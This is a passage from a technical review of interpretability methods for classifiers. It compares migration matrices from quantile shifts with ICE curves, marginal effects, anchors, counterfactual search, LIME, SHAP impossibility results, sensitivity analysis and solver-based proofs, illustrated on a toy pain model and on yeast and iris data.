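The curve therefore gives the position of the border, and comparing it with the curves for the other two classes identifies the class on the far side. The curve also shows that no third class appears further along, unless one fits between two neighbouring values of $z$. However, a sweep over 100 values of x1 for each of 2,500 patients requires 250,000 predictions, while QSM requires 5,000, one before and one after the shift for each patient.

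Averaging the curves over all patients gives a partial dependence plot, which hides the border completely. When x1 is above 0.3, the average probabilities are 0.38 for medium pain and 0.31 for each of the other classes. Medium pain has the highest average at every value of x1, although 60% of patients would enter or leave that class if x1 crossed 0.3. In the individual curves, 750 patients switch between medium and high pain, 750 switch between medium and no pain, and 1,000 stay at medium pain throughout.

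ICE curves are harder to use with many classes. With ten classes and 1,484 proteins, the yeast model requires 14,840 curves for a single feature. A long sweep is also more likely than a short shift to create unrealistic combinations of values.

### Gradients that vanish inside a region

Sweeping is unnecessary if the slope of the probability at the data point already indicates where the border is. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, one of the early papers on explaining single predictions, proposed an "explanation vector" based on this idea. For a data point $x_0$ with predicted class $g(x_0)$, it is the gradient

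$$\zeta(x_0) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\, P\big(Y \ne g(x_0) \mid X = x\big)\Big|_{x = x_0}.$$

The vector has one entry per feature. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature makes the current class less likely, and a large entry means that the feature has a strong influence at that point.

For the patient at (0.25, 0.9), both entries are zero. The tree's probabilities stay constant until x1 reaches 0.3, where they jump, so the gradient is zero inside every region and does not exist on the boundary. A patient at (0.05, 0.9), five times as far from the boundary, gets the same zero vector.

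Baehrens and colleagues recognised that the vector is zero where the probability is flat, so they replaced the classifier with a smooth approximation. The analyst labels the training points with the classifier's own predictions, then estimates the probability of each class at $x$ with a Parzen window, which counts nearby points and gives closer ones more weight. The analyst chooses the window width that makes the approximation agree best with the original classifier.

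Suppose the points are dense and evenly spread and the width is 0.02. The imitation then gives the patient a probability of about 0.006 of belonging to a class other than medium pain, and the explanation vector is about (0.88, 0). The vector correctly shows that x1 is the feature that matters and that increasing it leads out of the region. But extending the slope in a straight line until the probability reaches 0.5 would put the border 0.56 away, when it is really 0.05 away. The vector also combines all the other classes, so an analyst would need a separate gradient for each class to identify the one beyond the border.

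On the iris data, explanation vectors showed more of the neighbouring classes than the published QSM analysis did. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on all four measurements to separate versicolor from the other two species combined. The vectors for setosa and virginica pointed towards versicolor from opposite sides, mainly because setosa petals are smaller and virginica petals larger. The QSM analysis raised only petal width and found only the border between versicolor and virginica. However, the vectors could not reveal a border between setosa and virginica, because the classifier treated them as one class.

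### Measuring the effect of a chosen step

A forward marginal effect is the change in a prediction after a step of a chosen size. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, define it for any set $S$ of features as

$$\mathrm{fME}_{x,h_S} = \hat f(x_S + h_S,\ x_{-S}) - \hat f(x),$$

where $h_S$ contains the steps and $x_{-S}$ the features that stay fixed. They prefer it to a derivative because it is the exact change for the step in question, whereas a derivative describes a tangent that may leave the prediction function almost immediately. For trees, they add, derivatives are nearly always zero, but a large enough step crosses a cut-off and registers a change.

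If x1 rises by 0.1, the patient's probability of high pain rises by 0.7. That number does not show what happens along the way, so Scholbeck and colleagues add a non-linearity measure. It compares the prediction function along the path with the straight line $g$ that connects its two ends:

$$\mathrm{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 (\hat f(t) - g(t))^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 (\hat f(t) - \bar f)^2\,dt}.$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at the end, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction along the path. The measure equals 1 if the prediction changes in a straight line. It is negative if the average fits the path better than the line does.

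| Change to the patient | New position | Effect on probability of high pain | Non-linearity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 up by 0.04 | (0.29, 0.90) | 0 | undefined (no change along the path) |
| x1 up by 0.1 | (0.35, 0.90) | +0.7 | 0.67 |
| x1 up by 0.5 | (0.75, 0.90) | +0.7 | -1.70 |
| x1 up by 0.3, x2 down by 0.3 | (0.55, 0.60) | 0 | -1.00 |

In the last row, the shift skips the high-pain region, so the migration matrix records no change. The effect is also zero, but the measure of -1 shows that the probability changed during the step. A low value alone doesn't establish that a region was skipped, since the third row has an even lower value and involves only one ordinary crossing, close to the start of a long step. The analyst still has to look at the path to tell the two cases apart. Calculating the measure also takes several predictions along the path, and it would miss a region narrow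 enough to lie between them.

The predicted label can stay the same after a large change in its probability and switch after a tiny one. Effects on the probability therefore help an analyst judge how sure the model is, but locating the class regions requires the labels.

Scholbeck and colleagues also argue against averaging the effects over a whole dataset. Raising x1 by 0.1 changes the probability of high pain by 0.7 for about 75 of the 2,500 patients and by nothing for the rest, so the average is 0.021, although no patient's probability changes by that amount. They recommend fitting a second decision tree that divides the data into subgroups with similar effects, and averaging within each. In the pain model, this tree could isolate the patients with x1 between 0.2 and 0.3 and x2 above 0.7. These are the patients who cross the border, and their average effect is 0.7. The migration matrix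 gives the number of these patients but not where they lie in the feature space.

The example with real data uses housing data from Boston. Adding one room to the average home in a district raises the predicted median house value by $5,430 on average. In a subgroup of 113 districts with smaller homes and fewer residents of what the dataset calls "lower status", the average effect is $6,790. The effects also vary less within this subgroup, with a standard deviation of 31% of the mean, compared with 68% for all districts.

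### Rules that hold a prediction in place

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule about a few features that keeps the prediction the same, or nearly always the same, when the other features change at random. For the patient at (0.25, 0.9), the best rule is "x1 at most 0.3". When this rule holds, the classifier predicts medium pain for any value of x2. The rule covers 30% of patients.

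The rule describes only the inside of the region, and the prediction may or may not change beyond the rule's edge. Patients with x2 above 0.7 enter high pain at x1 = 0.3, but those with x2 between 0.3 and 0.7 remain in medium pain. The rule also does not show which class is on the other side. The exact cut-off depends on how many exceptions the analyst tolerates. If the prediction has to hold for only 95% of patients who satisfy the rule, the cut-off can move out to about 0.327.

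However, several anchors together can map a region. The patient at (0.80, 0.50) has the rule "x2 between 0.3 and 0.7", which covers 40% of patients. The two rules overlap in 12% of the square, so together they cover 58%, which is the entire medium-pain region. Anchors describe the space inside the region, whereas QSM identifies the classes that border it.

Forward marginal effects are much closer to QSM than anchors are, although Gerharz and colleagues write in their 2024 article that, to the best of their knowledge, anchors are the only other "methodologically similar" method. If QSM moves a feature from $x_i$ to $\tilde x_i$ and the forward marginal effect uses the step $\tilde x_i - x_i$ for that data point, both methods run the model on the same inputs. They differ in how they choose the step and in whether they record labels or probabilities. Anchors keep the features in the rule within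 a range while the others vary, and the points of interest are those whose predictions do not change.

The paper on forward marginal effects appeared in 2022, two years before the QSM article. Scholbeck and colleagues trace the same kind of step back to the "predictive effect" of Gelman and Pardoe (2007) and to a screening method that Morris published in 1991. ICE curves, which Gerharz and colleagues describe in their introduction, also contain both predictions that QSM compares. QSM seems to be new in combining a step measured in ranks with a table of changes between every pair of classes.

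### Searching for the nearest other class

A counterfactual explanation finds the smallest step that changes a data point's prediction, whereas with QSM or a forward marginal effect, the analyst chooses the step and then checks what happens to the prediction. For the patient at (0.25, 0.9), the smallest step is to raise x1 by just over 0.05, which changes the prediction to high pain.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, propose an algorithm called Growing Spheres for finding such a step. It needs no data apart from the point itself. It tries to minimise the cost

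$$c(x, e) = \lVert x - e \rVert_2 + \gamma \lVert x - e \rVert_0$$

over all points $e$ with a different predicted class. The first term is the ordinary straight-line distance. The second counts how many features differ and multiplies the count by a weight $\gamma$, because an explanation that changes two features is easier to read than one that changes fifty.

The algorithm deals with the two terms one after the other. With an initial radius of 0.02, it would go through these steps for the patient:

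1. Generate random points within 0.02 of the patient. All are in medium pain. If any had been in another class, the algorithm would have halved the radius and started again, to avoid overlooking a closer border.
2. Generate points in successively wider rings. Between 0.04 and 0.06, about one point in fifteen lies in high pain.
3. Keep the closest of these, perhaps (0.301, 0.904).
4. Undo the smallest change first. Resetting x2 to 0.9 leaves the point in high pain, so the reset stands. Resetting x1 as well would restore medium pain, so the algorithm stops at (0.301, 0.9).

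The last step matters more when there are many features. Suppose the patient had 48 more features that the model ignored. Random directions in fifty dimensions rarely point along x1, so even with 10,000 points per ring and very thin rings, the first high-pain point found would typically be about 0.09 away instead of 0.05. It would differ from the patient in all fifty features. Undoing the changes one by one would remove the 49 irrelevant ones and reduce the distance to about 0.05.

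In a test on 39,644 news articles from the website Mashable, a random forest used 58 features to predict whether an article had more than 1,400 shares. For one article that the forest predicted would be unpopular, Growing Spheres found that changing two features was enough to change the prediction to popular. The features were how often people had shared the least-shared Mashable article that this article linked to and how often they had shared articles with the same keywords.

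A nearest counterfactual can also show that two classes are direct neighbours, which a nonzero count in a migration matrix cannot. If $e$ is the closest point with a different class, every point on the straight line to it is closer and must have the original class. No third class can lie between them, so the two classes are neighbours, apart from exact ties. Random sampling finds the closest point only approximately, but the error shrinks as the analyst generates more points.

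Applied to all 2,500 patients, the search would assign about 725 medium-pain patients to high pain and another 725 to no pain, and the other 1,050 patients to medium pain. The resulting table contains every true pair of neighbouring classes in both directions and no false ones. It also avoids the zeros that QSM produces by shifting in the wrong direction. But the search reports only one class per patient, so a class slightly further away stays hidden unless it is the nearest for another patient. With 1,000 points per ring, the analysis would take roughly 18 million runs of the model.

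The search also needs a way to compare distances across features, such as a year of age with £1,000 of income. Laugel and colleagues do this by convention, assuming that all features have the same range. QSM avoids the problem when it shifts a single feature. Both methods can produce unrealistic points, especially Growing Spheres, which can generate values that nobody has ever observed. Laugel and colleagues accept this because they want to understand the classifier whether or not the generated points make sense.

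### How local is a local model?

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. For tabular data, it draws random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the data and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a linear model to the predicted probabilities, giving more weight to points near the one being explained, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation. By default, the width of the weighting is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.

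The explanation depends heavily on that width. For the patient at (0.25, 0.9), a simplified version that samples points evenly from a square and weights them equally gives three different explanations of the probability of high pain.

| Area sampled | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.04 of the patient on each feature | 0 | 0 |
| Within 0.1 of the patient on each feature | 3.94 | 0 |
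| The whole feature space | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The smallest area contains no border, so neither feature seems to matter. The middle area contains only the border at x1 = 0.3. Over the whole square, x2 seems more than twice as important as x1, although no change to x2 alone would move this patient out of the medium pain class. Each formula correctly summarizes its own area, but only the middle one would help someone judge how close this patient is to another class.

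Laugel, Renard and colleagues found the same problem in the real LIME software in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018). They trained a random forest on points forming two interlocking half-moons and used LIME to explain three predictions in different parts of the plane. The three fitted borders had similar slopes, close to the overall trend of the data, even though the forest's actual borders near the three points differed.

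Narrowing the weights did not solve the problem, so Laugel and colleagues first use Growing Spheres to find the nearest border and then sample points around that border instead of around the data point. For this patient, they would sample around a point near (0.3, 0.9), so the samples would be certain to include both medium and high pain. They measured how well each fitted model agreed with the classifier close to the original data point, with 1 as a perfect score. On a credit dataset, LIME scored 0.67 with its default width, 0.70 with a width tuned for the dataset, and 0.85 with the sampling moved to the border. On a tennis dataset, the corresponding scores were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.98.

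Centring a model on one border may still not be enough. The patient at (0.80, 0.50) is 0.2 away from both high pain and no pain, so a model centred on one border would not capture the other. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) makes this criticism in general terms, noting that capturing the local boundary may take several boundary points in different directions.

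LIME also explains one class at a time. Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023), in *LIPEx*, fit all the classes together, which is closer to what QSM does. Their explanation is a matrix $W$ with a row for each class and a column for each feature. Multiplying it by the features gives one score per class, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They choose $W$ so that these probabilities are close to the classifier's own for many altered versions of the input. The measure of closeness is the Hellinger distance,

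$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_c \big(\sqrt{p_c} - \sqrt{q_c}\big)^2},$$

which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no class in common. Between the two sides of the patient's border, it is about 0.58.

For this patient, a suitable version fitted close to the border would give x1 a higher weight in the row for high pain than in the row for medium pain. One matrix would then show which class gains and which loses as x1 rises. But the fitted model is linear in the features, so, like the yeast regression, it allows changes between two classes in only one direction. If the real classifier changes in both directions near the data point, the matrix cannot represent both.

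Zhu and colleagues tested LIPEx on text and images, altering the inputs by deleting words or parts of a picture. On text, LIPEx took about 53% less time than running LIME for every class. They also found that removing LIPEx's top-rated features changed the predicted class more often than removing the top-rated features of rival methods. They report no tests on the kind of data QSM is designed for, which is tables of numerical features like the pain or yeast data.

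### Where QSM fits in

QSM can survey many classes at once with little computation. It needs only two predictions per data point, works with classifiers that return only labels, and puts the results for any number of classes into one table. It does not show where the border is, how far away it is, or what lies outside the chosen direction, but for each of these, one of the other methods does.

The methods also work well in sequence. In the yeast analysis, QSM found 58 proteins whose predicted location changed when the mit score rose, but it could not show whether any of them had passed through another location on the way. An ICE sweep of those 58 proteins over the 78 observed values of mit would take 4,524 predictions and reveal every location they passed through at those values. The sweep could safely leave out the other 1,426 proteins in that model, because no protein can leave a location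 and return to it as mit rises. In a forest or a neural network, the sweep would need to include the unchanged points too.

### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Feature attribution methods score each feature's contribution to a prediction. People often use these scores to answer the kind of question that QSM addresses, such as whether raising x1 would raise the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of these methods, inferring a yes from a positive score can be no better than guessing.

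Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and another popular method called integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some reference data, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

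With all patients as the baseline, SHAP scores the contributions to the probability of high pain for the patient at (0.25, 0.9) as -0.32 for x1 and +0.17 for x2. They add up to -0.15 because this patient's probability is 0.1 and the average is 0.247. The negative score for x1 sensibly explains why this patient's probability is below average, but anyone who read it as "raising x1 would make high pain less likely" would have the direction wrong. The scores are also the same for every patient with x1 up to 0.3 and x2 above 0.7, so they don't show how close the border is.

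Three invented models with x1 as their only feature show why the problem is general. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the prediction minus the average. The values of x1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the patient's value is 0.25.

| Probability of high pain | At x1 = 0.25 | At x1 = 0.35 | Score for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 up to 0.3, then 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | -0.49 |
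| 0.1 up to 0.3, then 0.8 up to 0.3875, then 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 everywhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first two models are identical near the patient but have different scores because they differ far from the patient. The second and third have the same score, although raising x1 by 0.1 changes the prediction drastically in one and not at all in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model exists for every combination of score and behaviour near a data point.

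Therefore, no test based on the score can reliably distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. If a test correctly identifies one kind with probability $s$ in the worst case, it identifies the other with probability at most $1 - s$, which is no better than guessing with a biased coin.

The theorems have two main conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks can. The theorems do not apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear, for example. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable wherever it exists, because it does not depend on a baseline.

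Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the scores can fail outside the worst-case models in their theorems, which training may rarely produce. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, they show that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

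To find the right answers for these tests, they made 20 copies of each data point, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on the copies. The outputs essentially form a short ICE curve. They conclude that once the question is precise, repeated runs of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being different models that are about equally good. QSM does not rank features, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but equally good models can also have very different migration matrices.

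The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues don't apply to QSM, ICE curves or forward marginal effects either, because these methods report the model's outputs at particular points and do not divide a prediction among the features. One run establishes what the model predicts for this patient at x1 = 0.35. But without some knowledge of how the model works, no finite number of runs can rule out a narrow region of another class between 0.25 and 0.35.

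## What one-feature shifts miss and what exact methods can prove

In the adapted pain model, no change to a single feature can change the prediction for the patient at (0.25, 0.9) from medium pain to no pain. Raising x1 past 0.3 changes the prediction to high pain, and while x1 stays at 0.25, the model predicts medium pain for every value of x2. But raising x1 by 0.1 and lowering x2 by 0.7 moves the patient to (0.35, 0.2), where the model predicts no pain.

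### Effects that appear only in combination

Two features interact when changing them together has a different effect from the sum of changing each one alone. This is how Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, describe the term. For the patient above, four runs of the model are enough to measure the interaction. Suppose again that the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The probability of no pain is 0.1 at the start, 0.1 after the change to x1, 0.1 after the change to x2, and 0.8 after both. The interaction is

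$$0.8 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7,$$

so the whole effect comes from the combination.

About 525 of the 2,500 patients are in this position. They have x1 of at most 0.3 and x2 of at least 0.3, so both features must change for them to reach the "no pain" class. For the 300 of them with x2 between 0.3 and 0.7, changing only one feature, by any amount, leaves them in "medium pain".

This matters less for a map of neighbouring classes, because other patients cross the borders that these 300 cannot. A border cannot run parallel to every feature axis at once, so at almost any point on it, changing at least one of the features crosses it. If enough data points lay close to every border, shifting each feature separately in both directions would find all the direct neighbours.

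One-feature shifts can miss a predicted class when there are too few data points. Suppose a model has two classes and ten independent, evenly spread features, and predicts the rarer class only if all ten features exceed 0.7. Raising one feature by 0.3 moves a point into that region only if the other nine are already above 0.7. With 2,500 points, the chance that any of the ten upward shifts moves a point into the region is about 14%. Raising all ten features by 0.3 at once would move about 15 points into it.

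### How many joint shifts there are

With eight features, there are 6,560 possible shifts. This follows from the formula $3^p - 1$, where $p$ is the number of features and the 1 is the combination that changes nothing. Only 16 of these shifts change a single feature. Running all 6,560 on the 1,484 yeast proteins takes about 9.7 million predictions, which is feasible for a regression. But it would produce 6,560 ten-by-ten migration matrices, which is too many to read. These counts assume one shift size. With three sizes to choose from for each feature, the number of shifts rises to about 5.8 million.

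A reasonable compromise is to add only shifts of two features at a time. Eight features form 28 pairs, and each pair can shift in four ways, for 112 joint shifts. These would reveal the interaction in the pain model, but not a class reached only by shifting three features together.

Needing a joint shift doesn't always mean that features interact. In the yeast regression, each feature adds its own term to a location's score, so the scores contain no interactions. Two short shifts can still change the predicted location together when each is too short to change it alone. A longer shift of one feature would often change it too, whereas for the patient at (0.25, 0.9), no shift of a single feature changes the prediction, however long it is.

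### The case against moving one factor at a time

Researchers who work with simulations have argued for years about varying one input at a time. This is the most popular approach in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of a model's output. It starts from a baseline and changes each input in turn while keeping the others fixed. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that this is inefficient.

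Picture the possible inputs as a cube with sides of length 1 and the baseline at its centre. Moving one input by 1/2 leads to the middle of a face and never to a corner. All the points one can reach in this way lie on or inside the ball that just fits into the cube. In $p$ dimensions, the ball's share of the cube is

$$V_p = \frac{\pi^{p/2}}{2^p\,\Gamma(p/2 + 1)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% in two dimensions and 52% in three, but only 1.6% in eight and 0.25% in ten. In the 2019 journal version of their review, Saltelli and colleagues add that one-at-a-time moves do not even explore the ball, only a "hypercross" of lines through its centre. They examined 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and concluded that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly.

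The main weakness of one-at-a-time moves is that they never reach combinations in which several inputs are far from the baseline. With ten inputs, nearly the whole cube consists of such combinations. The volumes illustrate this vividly but slightly unfairly, since any finite number of runs covers zero volume, however well chosen.

QSM avoids part of this problem because it has no single baseline. Saltelli and colleagues count one-at-a-time moves as a global method if the analyst repeats them from many places in the input space, and QSM repeats them from every data point. In the pain model, an analyst who used the patient at (0.25, 0.5) as the only baseline would conclude that the model always predicts medium pain. Starting from all 2,500 patients reveals the other two classes. QSM also explores the corners of the square if the data include patients there.

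However, a one-feature shift ends at a point that differs from a real data point in only one feature. QSM therefore never tests combinations that are two or more changes away from all the data, which is why the ten-feature example is so hard for it. QSM can start only where there are data, whereas the analyst in a simulation study can place the starting points anywhere.

A migration matrix also doesn't show whether features interact. Raising a feature sometimes moves some points from class A to class B and others from B to A. Gerharz and colleagues note that the outcome may then depend on the feature's original value or on the other features, and suggest applying QSM to a narrower group of data points. But a model with only one feature could produce both changes if it predicted A at low and high values and B in between. Only a comparison like the one with four runs can establish that two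 features interact.

Saltelli and colleagues concede that moving a single factor is attractive because any change in the output must then be due to that factor. This is also the best argument for using QSM on one feature at a time.

### Pixels and words

Gerharz and colleagues say QSM can be applied to any classifier that uses a feature space and returns classes or class probabilities. An image classifier meets these conditions, since each pixel's brightness is a feature, but QSM would probably not reveal anything useful about one.

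MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, and a pattern of many pixels makes a digit a 7. Changing one pixel only adds or removes a speck, which does not make a 7 more like a 1. If a speck does change the prediction, the image was probably already very close to a boundary, or the classifier has an odd weakness at that spot. Finding such weaknesses can be worthwhile, but it reveals little about which digits the classifier treats as similar. Shifting pixels jointly is impractical because there are about $10^{374}$ possible joint shifts.

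Ranking the data does not work well for pixels either. If a pixel is blank in 95% of the images and all ties move together, a shift of $q = 0.01$ gives all those images the pixel's 96th-percentile value, so the same grey dot appears in each. The shift cannot change a corner pixel that is blank in every image.

Text raises similar problems. If the features are word counts, most counts are zero in most documents, and raising one adds a word without specifying its position. In a film review, an extra "not" can reverse the meaning or make no sense, depending on where it goes. Many newer classifiers take the words in sequence as input and have no fixed features to shift, because the fifth word of one review doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another. Words also have no natural ranking from low to high.

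Analysts therefore usually change groups of pixels or words together, as Zhu and colleagues did when they deleted parts of a picture to test LIPEx. Dividing an image of a digit into four-by-four-pixel blocks reduces the 784 features to 49. But someone has to choose the groups, and deleting a block leaves a hole that no real image would have.

### Listing boxes and comparing scores

An analyst who has the fitted model, and not just its predictions, can sometimes compute the class regions instead of sampling them. This is easiest for a decision tree. Each leaf (an endpoint where the tree returns a class) covers a box defined by one interval per feature. Two boxes share a stretch of border if their intervals meet end to end on one feature and overlap on all the others.

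The adapted pain model has four boxes: the left strip and the arm, both medium pain, and the two corners on the right.

| Boxes compared | Intervals for x1 | Intervals for x2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left strip and lower corner | meet at 0.3 | overlap from 0 to 0.3 | medium pain borders no pain |
| Left strip and upper corner | meet at 0.3 | overlap from 0.7 to 1 | medium pain borders high pain |
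| Left strip and arm | meet at 0.3 | overlap from 0.3 to 0.7 | same class on both sides |
| Arm and lower corner | overlap from 0.3 to 1 | meet at 0.3 | medium pain borders no pain |
| Arm and upper corner | overlap from 0.3 to 1 | meet at 0.7 | medium pain borders high pain |
| Lower corner and upper corner | overlap from 0.3 to 1 | 0.4 apart | no shared border |

The classes "no pain" and "high pain" each have only one box, so the last row proves that they never touch, which no migration matrix could prove. The same check on the iris tree takes three comparisons and finds that all three species border one another, including setosa and virginica, whose border QSM missed.

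A tree with 100 leaves has 4,950 pairs of boxes, which a computer can compare almost instantly. But the forest with 500 trees and 50,000 splits has about 6,250 cut-offs per feature if it uses eight features equally. Together, these cut-offs divide the space into more than $10^{30}$ boxes, too many to compare in pairs.

For models with linear scores, such as the yeast regression, the analyst does not need to list anything. Two classes A and B are direct neighbours if their scores tie somewhere while every other class scores lower. One can test this by solving

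$$\max_{x,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_A(x) = s_B(x), \qquad s_A(x) - s_j(x) \ge t \ \text{ for all other classes } j,$$

with every feature kept within its observed range. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the largest possible $t$ is positive, A and B share a border. If it is negative, or if the two scores never tie, they do not touch.

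For the hypothetical protein from the yeast analysis, the cytoplasm and the mitochondria tie at a mit score of 0.375, where both score 0. The nucleus scores 0.15 there, so $t$ is -0.15 and the cytoplasm and the mitochondria are not neighbours. With its lower constant, the nucleus scores -0.15 at the same point, so $t$ is 0.15 and the two are neighbours.

For the 45 pairs of yeast locations, the analyst would solve 90 small linear programs, one per pair for each value of the yes-or-no feature. The result would cover borders in every direction, not only those a protein reaches as mit rises.

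### Reasoning about a neural network

Neural networks also divide the feature space into regions, but Mullins notes that describing those regions is neither intuitive nor clear, because each layer applies another non-linear step. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated solver to analyze these regions. Given a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, such a solver either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

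A space explanation is a formula about the features that guarantees one class. In symbols, a formula $\varphi$ explains class $c$ if

$$\forall x:\ \varphi(x) \Rightarrow k^*(x) = c.$$

To find one for a given data point, Labbaf and colleagues go through these steps.

1. Write the whole network as a set of conditions, together with the permitted range of each feature.
2. Add the condition that the prediction is *not* $c$. The solver can satisfy these conditions, since the network also predicts other classes.
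3. Add the data point's exact feature values. Now the conditions contradict each other, because the network does predict $c$ at that point, and the solver produces a proof of the contradiction.
4. Extract from the proof a more general statement about the features, known as a Craig interpolant. It is true of the data point and still contradicts the conditions from step 2.

The statement from step 4 is a space explanation. It holds at the data point, and every location where it holds has the same predicted class. For the pain patient at (0.25, 0.9), "x1 is at most 0.3" and the narrower "x1 is at most 0.28" would both be valid. The first looks like an anchor, but its guarantee covers every location in the region and does not depend on a sample. Space explanations can also combine features in one inequality, so their edges can be slanted. In the heart attack network, for example, they captured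 a relationship between a patient's age and cholesterol level.

Labbaf and colleagues tested this on three networks.

| Network | Features | Classes | Hidden units | Data points explained | Average time per data point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 2 | 50 | 303 | 0.03 to 0.04 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 7 | 40 in three layers | 50 | 0.3 to 0.4 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 200 | 50 | 9 to 11 s |

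These times are impressive for results that come with a proof, but the explanations vary a great deal. One of the five interpolation procedures always returned only the original data point, which is correct but useless. Another produced formulas averaging 67,331 inequalities for the digits. For the heart network, exhaustive simplification shortened one procedure's formulas from 51 inequalities to about 4, which a person could read, but it increased the average time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On the other two networks, it exceeded the two-hour limit for the whole set of data points.

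The method scales better with input size than with network depth. As the digit images grew from 100 to 2,500 pixels, its running time stayed fairly stable, while that of VeriX, an earlier method, rose steeply. VeriX queries its solver once for every feature, whereas a space explanation needs only one query. When Labbaf and colleagues increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, their method slowed down more than VeriX. They attribute this to their solver, which has no optimisations for neural networks, and leave convolutional networks (the kind widely used for images) to future work. Even the digit network has only about 159,000 fitted parameters, while many image classifiers in practical use have millions.

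### Which features have to change

Solvers can also determine exactly which features matter for a prediction and how they interact. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the predicted class while all the others stay fixed. The formal attribution of a feature is the share of abductive explanations that include it.

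| Patient (medium pain) | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.90) | {x1} | {x1} | 1 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.50) | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.80, 0.50) | {x2} | {x2} | 0 | 1 |

The patient in the second row is one of the 300 for whom changing a single feature cannot change the prediction of medium pain. Keeping either feature at its current value is enough to preserve that prediction, so both must change to alter it. A contrastive explanation with two features proves this for changes of any size.

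In the first row, the attribution of zero for x2 is misleading, because this patient cannot reach "no pain" unless x2 falls. It is zero because a contrastive explanation allows a change to any other class, and changing x1 alone leads to "high pain". A physician who specifically wants "no pain" should ask for the smallest set of features that can produce that class, which is {x1, x2}. This requires changing only one condition in the solver, and the answer is more useful here than the attribution.

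Exact attributions are slow to compute because a prediction can have a vast number of abductive explanations. Suppose a prediction depends on 50 features in 25 separate pairs, and changing it requires changing both members of some pair. An abductive explanation then has to fix one feature from every pair, so there are $2^{25}$ possible explanations, or about 34 million. Yu and colleagues prove that calculating attributions is #P-hard even when all the contrastive explanations are given and each contains only two features. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

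They therefore propose an approximation that the analyst can stop at any time. The program first looks for contrastive explanations, which also produces a varied set of abductive ones. When that slows down, it switches to looking for abductive explanations directly. If it runs to the end, the attributions are exact.

### Proving that two classes never touch

Labbaf and colleagues explain individual predictions and do not report a search for neighbouring classes, but the same kind of encoding would allow one. For two classes A and B, the analyst would replace the condition "the prediction is not $c$" with

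$$s_A(x) = s_B(x) \quad \text{and} \quad s_A(x) \ge s_j(x) \ \text{ for all other classes } j,$$

and leave the features free. A network's scores change without jumps, so wherever the two regions touch, A and B must tie for the highest score. If the solver proves that no such tie exists, the regions do not touch anywhere within the permitted ranges. If it finds one, it returns the location, and the analyst can run the network around it to check whether A and B really share a stretch of border or only a corner.

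A stronger version uses two copies of the model to search for a location in A and another in B that differ by at most $d$ on every feature. If no such pair exists, changing each feature by at most $d$ can't turn A into B, even if all the features change at once. In the pain model, this holds for no pain and high pain with any $d$ below 0.4. A zero in a migration matrix, by contrast, only gives an upper bound on the share of patients whose predicted class would change this way.

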